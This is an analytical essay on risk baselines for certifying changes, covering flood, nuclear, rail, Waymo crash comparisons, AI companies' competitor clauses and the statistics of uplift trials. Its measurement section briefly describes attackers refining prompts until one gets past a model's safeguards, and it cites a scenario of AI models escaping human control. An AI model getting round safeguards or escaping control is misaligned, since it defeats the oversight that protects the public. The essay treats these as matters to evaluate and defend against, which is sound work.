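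To be approved, the change must meet the numerical criteria, comply with existing regulations (unless the operator seeks an exemption), preserve the plant's safety margins and its multiple layers of protection, and come with a plan for monitoring its effects. The NRC treats the boundaries between regions as approximate because the model's uncertainties are too large for a sharp line.

The guide also limits how improvements can be used to offset added risks. An operator who submits several changes together may count the reductions against the increases, but should not trade a higher risk from fairly likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, for a lower risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. One reason for caution is that the two estimates may not be equally reliable. Overestimating the earthquake risk would make the improvement look larger than it is, which would allow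 a real increase elsewhere.

### Automated vehicles

For automated vehicles, the baseline is usually human driving. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving proposed in 2017 that regulators license automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, a condition called a *positive risk balance*. Taken literally, this is stricter than a rule that risk must not rise, because a vehicle exactly as dangerous as a human driver would fail.

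The human benchmark is harder to build than the engineer's model of the existing river. Researchers usually divide the crashes in police records by an estimate of the miles that people drove. They then have to make the two sides comparable in several respects:

- *Roads and vehicles.* If the automated fleet carries passengers only on city streets, motorway miles and heavy lorries have to come out of the human figures. Researchers may also give more weight to the parts of a city where the fleet drives most.
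- *Units.* If 1,000 two-car crashes occur over 500 million miles, there are two crashes per million miles, but four *crashed vehicles*. A company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so the right comparison is four. Using two would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.
- *Reporting.* A US company has to report its automated vehicles' crashes to the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, whereas human drivers often don't call the police. NHTSA has estimated that police records miss about 32% of injury crashes. Correcting for this multiplies the human rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.5.

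Correcting the human benchmark for unreported crashes can change the result substantially. An automated fleet with 80% fewer injury crashes than the corrected benchmark would have only 71% fewer than the police records show. A fleet with 20% fewer than the corrected benchmark would appear to be 18% worse than human drivers without the correction. Because the fleet and human figures come from different records, an error in the correction directly affects the result, whereas an error shared by two runs of a flood model might cancel out.

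The most detailed published comparisons concern Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) used data up to January 2025 and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries than the human benchmark. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). The researchers worked for Waymo, but they took the crash reports from NHTSA's public data.

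Insurance claims offer a partly separate check. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with a benchmark drawn from more than 500,000 claims against human drivers. Waymo had 9 claims for property damage, where the benchmark predicted 78, and 2 for bodily injury, where it predicted 26. The count of 2 is small, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is only about 7. Liability claims differ from crash counts because they largely exclude crashes in which someone else hit a taxi that was not at fault.

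Neither comparison can show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. Human drivers would cause only about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles at the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles used in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). That paper calculates that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the human one. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely but doesn't prove it.

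The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used. The average includes people who are drunk or asleep at the wheel. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a more demanding benchmark of "careful and competent" human drivers, so a vehicle could be safer than the average driver and still fall short of it.

A comparison per mile can also miss a rise in total crashes. If driverless taxis crash half as often per mile but are so convenient that people travel three times as far by car, there will be 50% more crashes. Some of those trips would otherwise have been by train, which is safer than either kind of car.

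### How much of an increase to allow

The tests differ on three design choices:

| Test | Tolerance | Limit on the total risk | Can a gain offset a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-rise rule | 0.00 feet | None | No |
| GAMAB | Zero overall | None | Yes |
| EU reference system | Zero | Indirect: the reference must still qualify for approval | Sometimes |
| 10 CFR 50.59 | "Minimal" | Limits on radiation barriers | Not between its criteria |
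| Regulatory Guide 1.174 | Up to about 10⁻⁵ core-damage accidents a year | 10⁻⁴ a year for increases in Region II | Within limits |
| Positive risk balance | Below zero: harm must fall | None | Yes |

A zero tolerance is simple to state and hard to bargain over. If each project adds nothing, any number of them can go ahead without raising the total. But almost any physical change has some effect, so whether a project meets a zero limit depends on rounding or on the limits of the model. A safety analyst who looks hard enough at a new valve will find some way it could fail. The old nuclear criterion set operators this kind of limit, and the NRC's move to "minimal" was sensible.

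A small tolerance allows harmless changes, but someone then has to decide how small it should be and track the total increase. Ten changes that each add 9 × 10⁻⁷ all fall in Region III, but together they add almost 10⁻⁵. The NRC therefore expects reviewers to consider the cumulative effect of changes at a plant. Its staff acknowledged that a more generous limit was possible in theory, but chose to allow only small increases because the estimates were uncertain and new safety problems kept emerging even in a mature industry.

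### Whether to limit the total as well

Assessing only the increase in risk takes less work than assessing the total, and is often more reliable. The NRC notes that an operator has fewer modelling uncertainties to address when only the change in risk matters, because the proposed change affects only part of the model. Assessing only the increase also avoids blaming applicants for dangers they did not create, such as blaming a landowner for a river that already floods badly.

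This argument is weaker for a nuclear plant, because the applicant also controls the existing risk. If a plant is already dangerous, it is reasonable to require the operator to improve it before adding to the danger. A cap on total risk does this, but it requires an estimate of absolute risk.

The NRC compromises by asking for the total risk only when the increase is large enough to justify the work. This seems the best of these designs, since it keeps the simpler test for small changes without letting a dangerous plant become much worse. The EU's condition on reference systems achieves something similar with less work, because the proposer only has to make a comparison but cannot choose a baseline that is itself unacceptable.

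### Whether one group's gain can offset another's loss

A railway might replace its signalling to run faster and more frequent trains. The new signals would prevent collisions between trains, but people who live beside the line would have more trains to avoid at its level crossings.

| Group | People | Expected deaths a year, before | Expected deaths a year, after | Each person's annual risk, before → after (per million) |
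|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 2.0 → 1.2 |
| Track workers | 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 50 → 40 |
| Crossing users | 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 20 → 50 |
| **Total** | | **2.30** | **1.78** | |

Expected deaths fall by 23%, so the project passes a test of total risk such as GAMAB. A rule like the no-rise rule would still forbid it, because the risk to each crossing user rises to two and a half times what it was.

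The Common Safety Method might or might not catch the problem, because when a proposer estimates risk explicitly, the criteria may apply to each hazard separately or to all of them combined. A separate test for collisions at level crossings would reveal the increase, but only because that hazard happens to fall mostly on one group. If the same project had made trains safer by day and more dangerous by night, a single figure for collisions could hide the added risk to people who work night shifts.

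The case for adding everyone's risk together is that it saves more lives. A strict veto for each group would block the new signalling, and about one more person would die every two years. It could also block a very large gain to many people because of a very small loss to a few.

The argument against this is that crossing users bear the extra risk while passengers get the benefit, and nobody has asked the crossing users whether they accept it. Germany's Ethics Commission took a related position on automated vehicles. It thought that programming them to reduce the total number of injuries could be justified, but that the people who create the risks of travel must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

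A new system can lower each person's risk and still hurt or kill some people who would have been safe under the old one. An automated car that crashes far less often than human drivers will still sometimes hit a pedestrian whom a human driver would have missed. That pedestrian may have faced a lower risk beforehand, because the car was less likely to hit any given person. A certifier can only assess the risk beforehand, and on that basis a new system could leave every group better off.

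Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the benchmark, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists, so pedestrians and cyclists shared in the overall improvement. None of the 11 crash types showed a statistically significant increase. For the rarer types, though, there were too few crashes to rule out a real increase.

The railway could often avoid the choice by using some of its gain to protect the people who lose. If it built footbridges that brought deaths among crossing users back to 0.20 a year, total deaths would fall further, to 1.48, and no group would be worse off. A test that required both a lower total and no more than a small increase for any one group would give the railway a reason to build the footbridges. The regulator would have to name the groups in advance, because a proposer who chose them afterwards could put crossing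 users and passengers in one group, whose average risk would fall.

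## Which baseline should an AI deployment be compared with?

The flood rule sets the engineer's baseline, but no such rule covers general-purpose AI models. A company could compare its new model with the world before modern AI, the best tools people can already get, its own previous model, a competitor's model, or the people whose work the model would do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief for the London non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes most of these options.

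### One model, five verdicts

In an invented example, a company plans to sell a model for testing the security of computer networks. Customers would use it to find weaknesses in their own networks, a job they now give to human consultants, but amateurs could use it to break into other people's. Researchers give 100 amateurs a week to break into a practice network using the model with its safeguards on, and 30 succeed. The company has decided in advance that up to 2 more successes per 100 than the baseline count as no added risk.

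| Baseline | Successes out of 100 | Added by the new model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and manuals, without modern AI | 10 | +20 | Fail |
| Best tool already available: an open-weight model without safeguards | 29 | +1 | Pass |
| The company's previous model | 22 | +8 | Fail |
| A competitor's model, due out next month | 36 | −6 | Pass |
| Human consultants | 11 | +19 | Fail |

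The new model is the same in every row. Consultants give the amateurs almost no help because they refuse to test a network until the customer proves he owns it. The human baseline might favour the model on a different harm. If consultants accidentally knock a customer's system offline in 3 tests out of 100 and the model does so in 1, the model passes on accidental damage even though it fails on break-ins.

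Two of the other baselines have weaknesses. A company that compares a model with its own previous one faces an easier test if the previous one was dangerous. North Carolina does not let a landowner count unpermitted building work as part of the existing river, but AI models have no permits, so the previous model may never have passed any test. The competitor's model is not out yet, so that comparison depends on a forecast, which will be wrong if the competitor cancels the launch.

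The right baseline for a certificate of no added risk is whatever the amateurs would use if the company held its model back, which may not match any row of the table. Suppose half of them would find the open-weight model and the rest would rely on search engines. Then 19.5 out of 100 would succeed on average, and the new model would add 10.5. The company can use the open-weight figure of 29 only if it can show that nearly everyone who wants to break into a network already knows about that model and can run it.

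### What the companies' frameworks allow

Large AI developers publish *safety frameworks*, which describe the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards they will apply to models that have them. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen frameworks in October 2025. At least six, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models.

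Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since changed its position. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". However, Anthropic wrote that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

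That exception is absent from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and follows a complete rewrite in February. But the rewrite did not replace the exception with a fixed limit. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says that it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

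The current policy still allows what Anthropic calls *marginal risk analysis*: arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively low, given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. Extra conditions apply if Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead. Its published Risk Report must then

- compare its models and safeguards with those of relevant competitors;
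- explain how the comparison affected its assessment;
- describe any benefits of continuing;
- report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the report must have approval from both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

An appendix on competitors, already in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), contains only commitments to be more careful. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If all its competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their efforts. The appendix contains no commitment for the case the old exception addressed, where competitors are close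 behind and have weak safeguards. Anthropic (2026) has clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

Anthropic also uses a fixed baseline in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold depends on whether a well-resourced team could use a model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. For the baseline, Anthropic suggests in a footnote imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A competitor's release in 2026 therefore can't make Anthropic's model look less dangerous on this test, though it can still affect how Anthropic decides to respond to the danger.

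OpenAI also mixes baselines. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, uses "tools available in 2021" as the baseline for measuring how much a model helps novices with known biological or chemical threats. The competitor clause is in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which says that OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of its own models if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

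OpenAI may change or remove that clause. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes layers of protection from training to deployment. A search found no new version of the framework, so the April 2025 clause may still be in force.

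The other four companies had narrower or vaguer provisions in October 2025, which they may have changed since:

- Google DeepMind could lower the security around a model if publicly available models with weaker security had much the same capabilities.
- Meta treated a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model".
- Microsoft considered how much a model helped beyond existing tools, including open-weight models.
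- Amazon looked for a material increase in what people could do with public research and existing tools, such as internet search.

Microsoft and Amazon were therefore closer to using the best available tools as the baseline than any particular competitor's model. Meta's wording, taken literally, is the most permissive. If two companies release equally dangerous models, each can say that the catastrophe could have happened without its own, so neither model counts as critical. (Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.)

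Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have developed cancer even without working at that mine. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a death that all of them helped cause.

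### The case for counting what is already available

If a criminal can get the same help from two models and only one has strong safeguards, he will use the other. The company with strong safeguards still pays for them, and its honest customers put up with mistaken refusals, but the safeguards prevent little crime. Safeguards can be expensive; Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

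Freezing the baseline at a past date also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all six companies, describes them in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A company that held itself to 2023 standards could fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards, and might not be able to keep to those standards without common rules for the industry. A frozen baseline also leaves out changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI.

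An earlier version of this argument concerned open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that anyone assessing the danger of open release should ask how much it adds to the danger from closed models and from older technology, such as search engines. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, they concluded that existing research was too weak to answer this. That conclusion is now out of date because it concerned the models of early 2024, which were far less capable than today's, and it never showed that open models added no risk. It is still right to ask what a model should be compared with.

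The argument works best for protecting a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft. If anyone can download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing another. The comparison is also easier to check than most, because outsiders can test the downloadable model themselves. The baseline risk is unlikely to fall later, since the developer can't recall copies that people have already made. A competitor that runs its model on its own servers, however, could strengthen its safeguards next week, and a company that had relaxed its own would then have the weakest in the industry.

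The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has its own test, based on "similarly safe or safer" models, and seems to make a related distinction. Williams and colleagues read the code as allowing a company to compare its model with open models when deciding how to secure its weights. They find it less clear whether a company may use competitors' models to justify weaker safeguards of other kinds.

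### Can a company show that the total risk stays the same?

Williams and colleagues argue that a company can justify relaxing its safeguards only if it establishes that another model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards, and that the change would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

A model's capability is hard to judge, even for the company that built it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model had crossed the relevant capability threshold. A company judging a competitor's model may have little more than press releases and scores from tests that it would have run differently. Companies have sometimes evaluated one another's models, which helps.

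Safeguards are even harder to compare. Competitors keep some of them secret, and a model's answers may not reveal measures that its developer took before release. Two companies can get equivalent protection from different techniques. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards.

If a company overestimates a competitor's capabilities or underestimates the competitor's safeguards, it has a reason to relax its own safeguards, which saves money. Even without any bias, a company that is 80% sure of each of the three points is only 51% sure of all three together, if its possible errors are independent.

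Older industries rarely accept this kind of reasoning. As Williams and colleagues remark, an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers. European railway law accepts an existing system as a reference only if it still qualifies for approval, and a competitor's model with inadequate safeguards would not meet that condition. The closest precedent is laboratory research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus, but those laboratories work under strict regulation.

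The third point depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, relaxing safeguards leaves the total risk unchanged only if criminals know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The example of the invented amateurs shows how much the first condition matters. The last condition is also doubtful, because one model may be better at finding a weakness in a network and another at exploiting it. Williams and colleagues think this condition is unlikely to hold.

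Accidents are different because the harm grows with the number of users. For example, a competitor's chatbot might have 20 million users and give dangerous health advice that seriously injures 10 people per million users each year. The company's own chatbot might have 50 million users but seriously injure only 2 per million because it has stricter safeguards.

| Company's own safeguards | Injuries from the competitor's chatbot | Injuries from the company's chatbot | Total |
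|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (2 per million) | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Relaxed to the competitor's level (10 per million) | 200 | 500 | 700 |
| Relaxed, but 10% safer than the competitor's (9 per million) | 200 | 450 | 650 |

After relaxing its safeguards to the competitor's level, the company could truthfully say that its chatbot was no more dangerous than one already on the market, but injuries would more than double. A second source may make little difference to a criminal, who needs help from only one model. But people who want health advice don't seek out the model with the weakest safeguards, so relaxing the company's safeguards would expose its own users to more bad advice.

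OpenAI could fairly reply that its clause doesn't cover health advice, since the framework tracks only severe harms from biological and chemical, cyber and AI self-improvement capabilities. But some catastrophic risks also grow with each deployment. Williams and colleagues consider a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. If a second model independently carries the same risk, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The risk could be higher if escaped models exchanged code or strategies.

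### Do the companies' own conditions solve the problem?

OpenAI's conditions meet some of these objections. A public announcement lets outsiders challenge the decision, and sharing information gives them something to check. But the company in the last row of the table satisfies the requirement to stay more protective than the competitor and still causes 350 more injuries a year. The separate condition about overall risk would block the change, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

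OpenAI says that it would stay more protective than the competitor used as the baseline, to avoid a race to the bottom. This stops a company from becoming the most dangerous in the industry, but ten companies could still all lower their safeguards to just above the level of the least careful one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards collectively over time. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges a similar danger of "risk creep", in which many small increases compound. Alaga and Chen have also analysed this problem.

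Anthropic's main answer is disclosure. Its policy requires it to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if Anthropic itself adds little to the industry's total. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the Risk Reports assess both overall and marginal risk, which gives Anthropic a way to signal that the whole industry has become too dangerous. Such a statement from a leading developer could help persuade a government to act, but Anthropic could publish it and still deploy the model.

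Admitting a risk may also have legal consequences. Williams and colleagues suggest that if a company recognises a danger, adds safeguards and later weakens them because of a competitor, it would find it harder to argue in court that any resulting harm was unforeseeable.

None of these conditions requires an outside certifier to sign the comparison.

### Would an absolute limit be better?

Some critics reject comparisons with competitors altogether. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues that a developer should estimate the total risk that its approach poses to society, and stop if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. The essay was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from advanced AI. None of the five frameworks it reviews, written between 2023 and early 2025,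 states how much remaining risk the company would accept or describes a process for estimating the probability of catastrophe.

A comparative test cannot show whether the total risk is acceptable. Five companies could each show that they add nothing to the danger created by the other four, while the five together create a risk that nobody should accept.

Stelling and colleagues argue more modestly for stating a limit. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A company that doesn't state a limit still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, but an implicit limit is hard for outsiders to examine. A stated limit also makes it obvious when the company later weakens its standards. They criticise words such as "acceptable" when these aren't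 tied to anything measurable. Both the old Anthropic policy and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* rely on that word.

The usual reply is that nobody can estimate the absolute risk well enough. Williams and colleagues observe that catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on circumstances and leave little evidence. Expert teams disagreed widely even about the risk from an ammonia store, which engineers understand far better than loss of control over AI. Collman and colleagues accept that the estimates would be uncertain, but want companies to publish them anyway, even if they are guesses, and revise them as they learn more. They cite NASA, which often publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would halt.

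Publishing a guess is worthwhile because others can then criticise its assumptions. Whether the guess can support a limit depends on how credible estimates compare with that limit. If credible estimates of a catastrophe run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a limit of 1 in 1,000 leaves the decision to whoever makes the estimate, which at present is usually the developer. If every credible estimate is above the limit, even a very rough one is enough to justify stopping. Collman and colleagues suspect that an honest accounting would put every credible estimate above the limit, but many developers disagree, so the dispute is partly about how dangerous AI is as well as how to measure the danger.

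Anthropic's current policy partly matches their position. In its Risk Reports, the company must analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk, but the policy sets no numerical limit.

A fixed historical baseline, such as the tools of 2021, is a compromise between an absolute limit and a comparison with today's tools. The certifier still only has to measure a difference, but a competitor's careless release can't raise the baseline. The invented security model fails this test because it exceeds the baseline by 20 successes in 100. However, the open-weight model already accounts for 19 of those, so the result is little help in predicting what would happen if the company withheld its own model.

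A regulator could use both baselines, much as the NRC considers the total risk as well as the increase when a nuclear plant's operator proposes a sizeable change. It might allow up to 2 more successes than with today's tools, provided that the total rise since 2021 stayed below 15. The security model would then fail because of another developer's tool, and the company could fairly complain that someone else had used up the allowance. Refusing the model would prevent 1 success in 100 if the amateurs all turned to the open-weight model, but more than 10 if half of them had never heard of it.

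## How can the added risk of an AI deployment be measured?

The invented security model passed one of its comparisons because 30 out of 100 amateurs broke into the practice network with it, against 29 out of 100 with the open-weight model, and the tolerance was 2 extra successes. A second experiment with different amateurs would probably have given different counts, perhaps 35 and 26. With groups of 100, the 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true differences that fit the data) runs from 12 fewer successes per 100 to 14 more. The model should not have passed, because its certifier would have been promising an increase of at most 2 when the data also fit an increase of 14.

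### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Most experiments look for an effect. The researcher starts by assuming that there is none, and gives up that assumption only if it would make the results very unlikely. Otherwise the researcher reports "no significant difference". This result can mean that there is no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one, so a company could get it for almost any model by testing the model on three people.

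A *non-inferiority test* reverses the starting assumption. Drug researchers use it to show that a new treatment, which may be cheaper or easier to take, is not much worse than the old one. Let $p_w$ be the rate of harm with the deployment and $p_b$ the rate at the baseline. The test assumes at the start that the deployment adds at least the *margin* τ, which is the certificate's tolerance:

$$H_0:\; p_w - p_b \ge \tau$$

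The deployment passes only if the data rule out an added risk of τ or more. To test this, the analyst calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference in risk and checks that its upper end is below τ. A deployment that adds exactly τ then has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. A small experiment gives a wide interval, so it now makes the applicant less likely to pass, which is appropriate when refusal is the default.

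The margin can't be zero, because if the two rates are exactly equal, the upper end of the confidence interval for their difference falls below zero in only 2.5% of experiments, however many people take part. A flood engineer can certify 0.00 feet because a flood model gives the same answer when it is run twice on the same inputs. Someone who samples people, or the partly random outputs of a language model, has to allow some increase and choose the amount before seeing the results.

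The number of people or runs needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_w(1-p_w) + p_b(1-p_b)\,]}{(\tau - (p_w - p_b))^2}$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for the 2.5% chance of a lucky pass, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% *power*, the chance that a deployment with the assumed rates will pass. The table assumes that the deployment's true added risk is zero.

| Rate of harm on both sides | Margin | Number needed in each group |
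|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 percentage points | 8,200 |
| 6.6% | 2 percentage points | 2,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 15,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 62,700 |

The first row is close to the security model's case, so that model's developer would have needed about 80 times as many amateurs. Even then, one harmless deployment in five would fail the test. Halving the margin quadruples the number needed.

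### A trial in a real laboratory

Even good research can fall far short of what a certificate needs, as the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology shows. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 people could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. Between June and August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the staff gave no technical instruction.

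The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the internet group, 5 of 76 people managed it (6.6%), compared with 4 of 77 in the AI group (5.2%). It would be easy to conclude that AI added nothing. A simple calculation of the interval shows why that doesn't follow:

$$\frac{4}{77} - \frac{5}{76} = -1.4 \text{ points}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{0.052 \times 0.948}{77} + \frac{0.066 \times 0.934}{76}} = 3.8 \text{ points}$$

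Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range from −8.8 to +6.1 points. Hong and colleagues use a method that is more reliable for small counts, and report −9.9 to +6.9. An increase of 6.9 points would slightly more than double the internet group's success rate. Both ranges extend above 5 points, so the trial fails a non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 points and would also fail with a margin of 5.

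The researchers designed the trial to detect a large benefit from AI, not to test non-inferiority, and expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Both groups succeeded much less often than that. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Certifying that AI raised the success rate by less than 2 percentage points would have required about 2,400 people in each group, more than 30 times as many as took part, for eight weeks each.

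The rest of the evidence suggests that the AI helped somewhat. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a novice with AI was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI raised the success rate at all. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. Analyses chosen after seeing the results deserve less weight than planned ones, but a certifier can't ignore them when the best single estimate is a 42% relative increase in the chance of success.

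A certifier also has to be more suspicious of carelessness in a non-inferiority test than in an ordinary trial. People who drop out or ignore their instructions tend to make the two groups more alike, which hides the effect the researcher hopes to find in an ordinary trial but helps the applicant in a non-inferiority test. Some members of the AI group hardly used the models, and four people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI as a study aid. (Leaving out those four did not change the conclusions.) A task that is too hard also makes the groups look alike, because if nobody can finish it, both groups will score the same whatever the AI can do.

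One remedy is to add a third group that gets help known to work, such as an experienced biologist at each bench. If this group does no better than the internet group, the task is poor at detecting the effect of any help, and equal scores for the AI and internet groups are little evidence that the AI adds no risk.

### Which outcome, and which humans?

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect with models from the same period. Novices worked on biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific or technical background alternated between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one task each, either with AI or without it. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% confidence interval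 2.63 to 6.87).

The two studies are compatible. A language model can explain how to grow cells without helping someone notice that the cells look unhealthy, and both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But a certifier would reach different decisions depending on the study used, because a claim of no added capability is clearly false on the computer tasks and remains unproven in the laboratory. A company that could choose the outcome after seeing both results would choose the laboratory one, so the certificate has to name the outcome in advance and explain how it relates to actual harm. Laboratory work is closer to the harm, although Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would also have to do.

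Human baselines need to be measured as carefully as performance with AI. Zhang and colleagues also compared novices using AI with experts working without it. The novices did better on three of the four question sets for which expert scores existed. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and more time might have raised their scores and made the AI's benefit look smaller.

Measuring the human baseline, even under imperfect conditions, is better than guessing it. The trial's planners estimated that 18.8% of the internet group would succeed, and a survey of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12.0%, but 6.6% did. If a company had skipped the internet group, relied on the planners' estimate, and found that 15% of people succeeded with its model, it would have reported a fall in risk when the success rate had more than doubled.

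Both studies tested models from 2025, so neither could support a certificate for a current model. A search found no laboratory trial of this kind with models released in 2026.

### Harms too rare to count

Some harms are so rare that the evaluator may never see one. If a model fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

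$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. That may not be low enough, because a service that answers 10 million requests a day could still fail nearly 10,000 times a day.

Comparing two rare failure rates takes many more runs. If both systems fail once in 1,000 runs and the margin is also 1 in 1,000, the test needs the 15,700 runs per group shown in the table. A deployment that almost never fails can be tested with fewer runs. Its added risk can't exceed its own absolute risk, because the baseline risk can't be less than zero. Completing 3,000 runs without a failure is therefore enough to bound the added risk at 1 in 1,000, with no runs of the baseline system. This doesn't work for a system that does fail once in 1,000 runs, since it has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000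 runs without a failure.

All these figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 prompts repeated 100 times each. If the model responds to a given prompt in the same way every time, the evaluator has really made 30 observations, and the limit on the failure rate is about 10%. If repeated runs of the same prompt are only weakly correlated, at 0.1, the effective number of runs is

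$$\frac{3{,}000}{1 + (100 - 1)\times 0.1} \approx 275$$

and the limit is about 1.1%, or 11 times the figure that a naive calculation would give.

Deliberate misuse breaks the assumption more seriously. If one wording in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards, an evaluator who tries 3,000 random wordings has a 74% chance of finding nothing. An attacker instead learns from each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. Once he finds a wording that works, he uses it every time and may share it. The evaluator's limit would still be correct for random wordings, but it would not apply to the attacker, who now succeeds on nearly every attempt.

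For misuse, counting attackers makes more sense than counting prompts. An evaluator could give 30 skilled people a week each to defeat the safeguards, without letting them share what they learn. If all 30 fail, the rule above gives a limit of about 10% on the share of similar attackers who would succeed in a week. This is a much weaker claim than "below 1 in 1,000", but it describes the people who pose the risk.

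### Comparing systems when nobody knows the right answer

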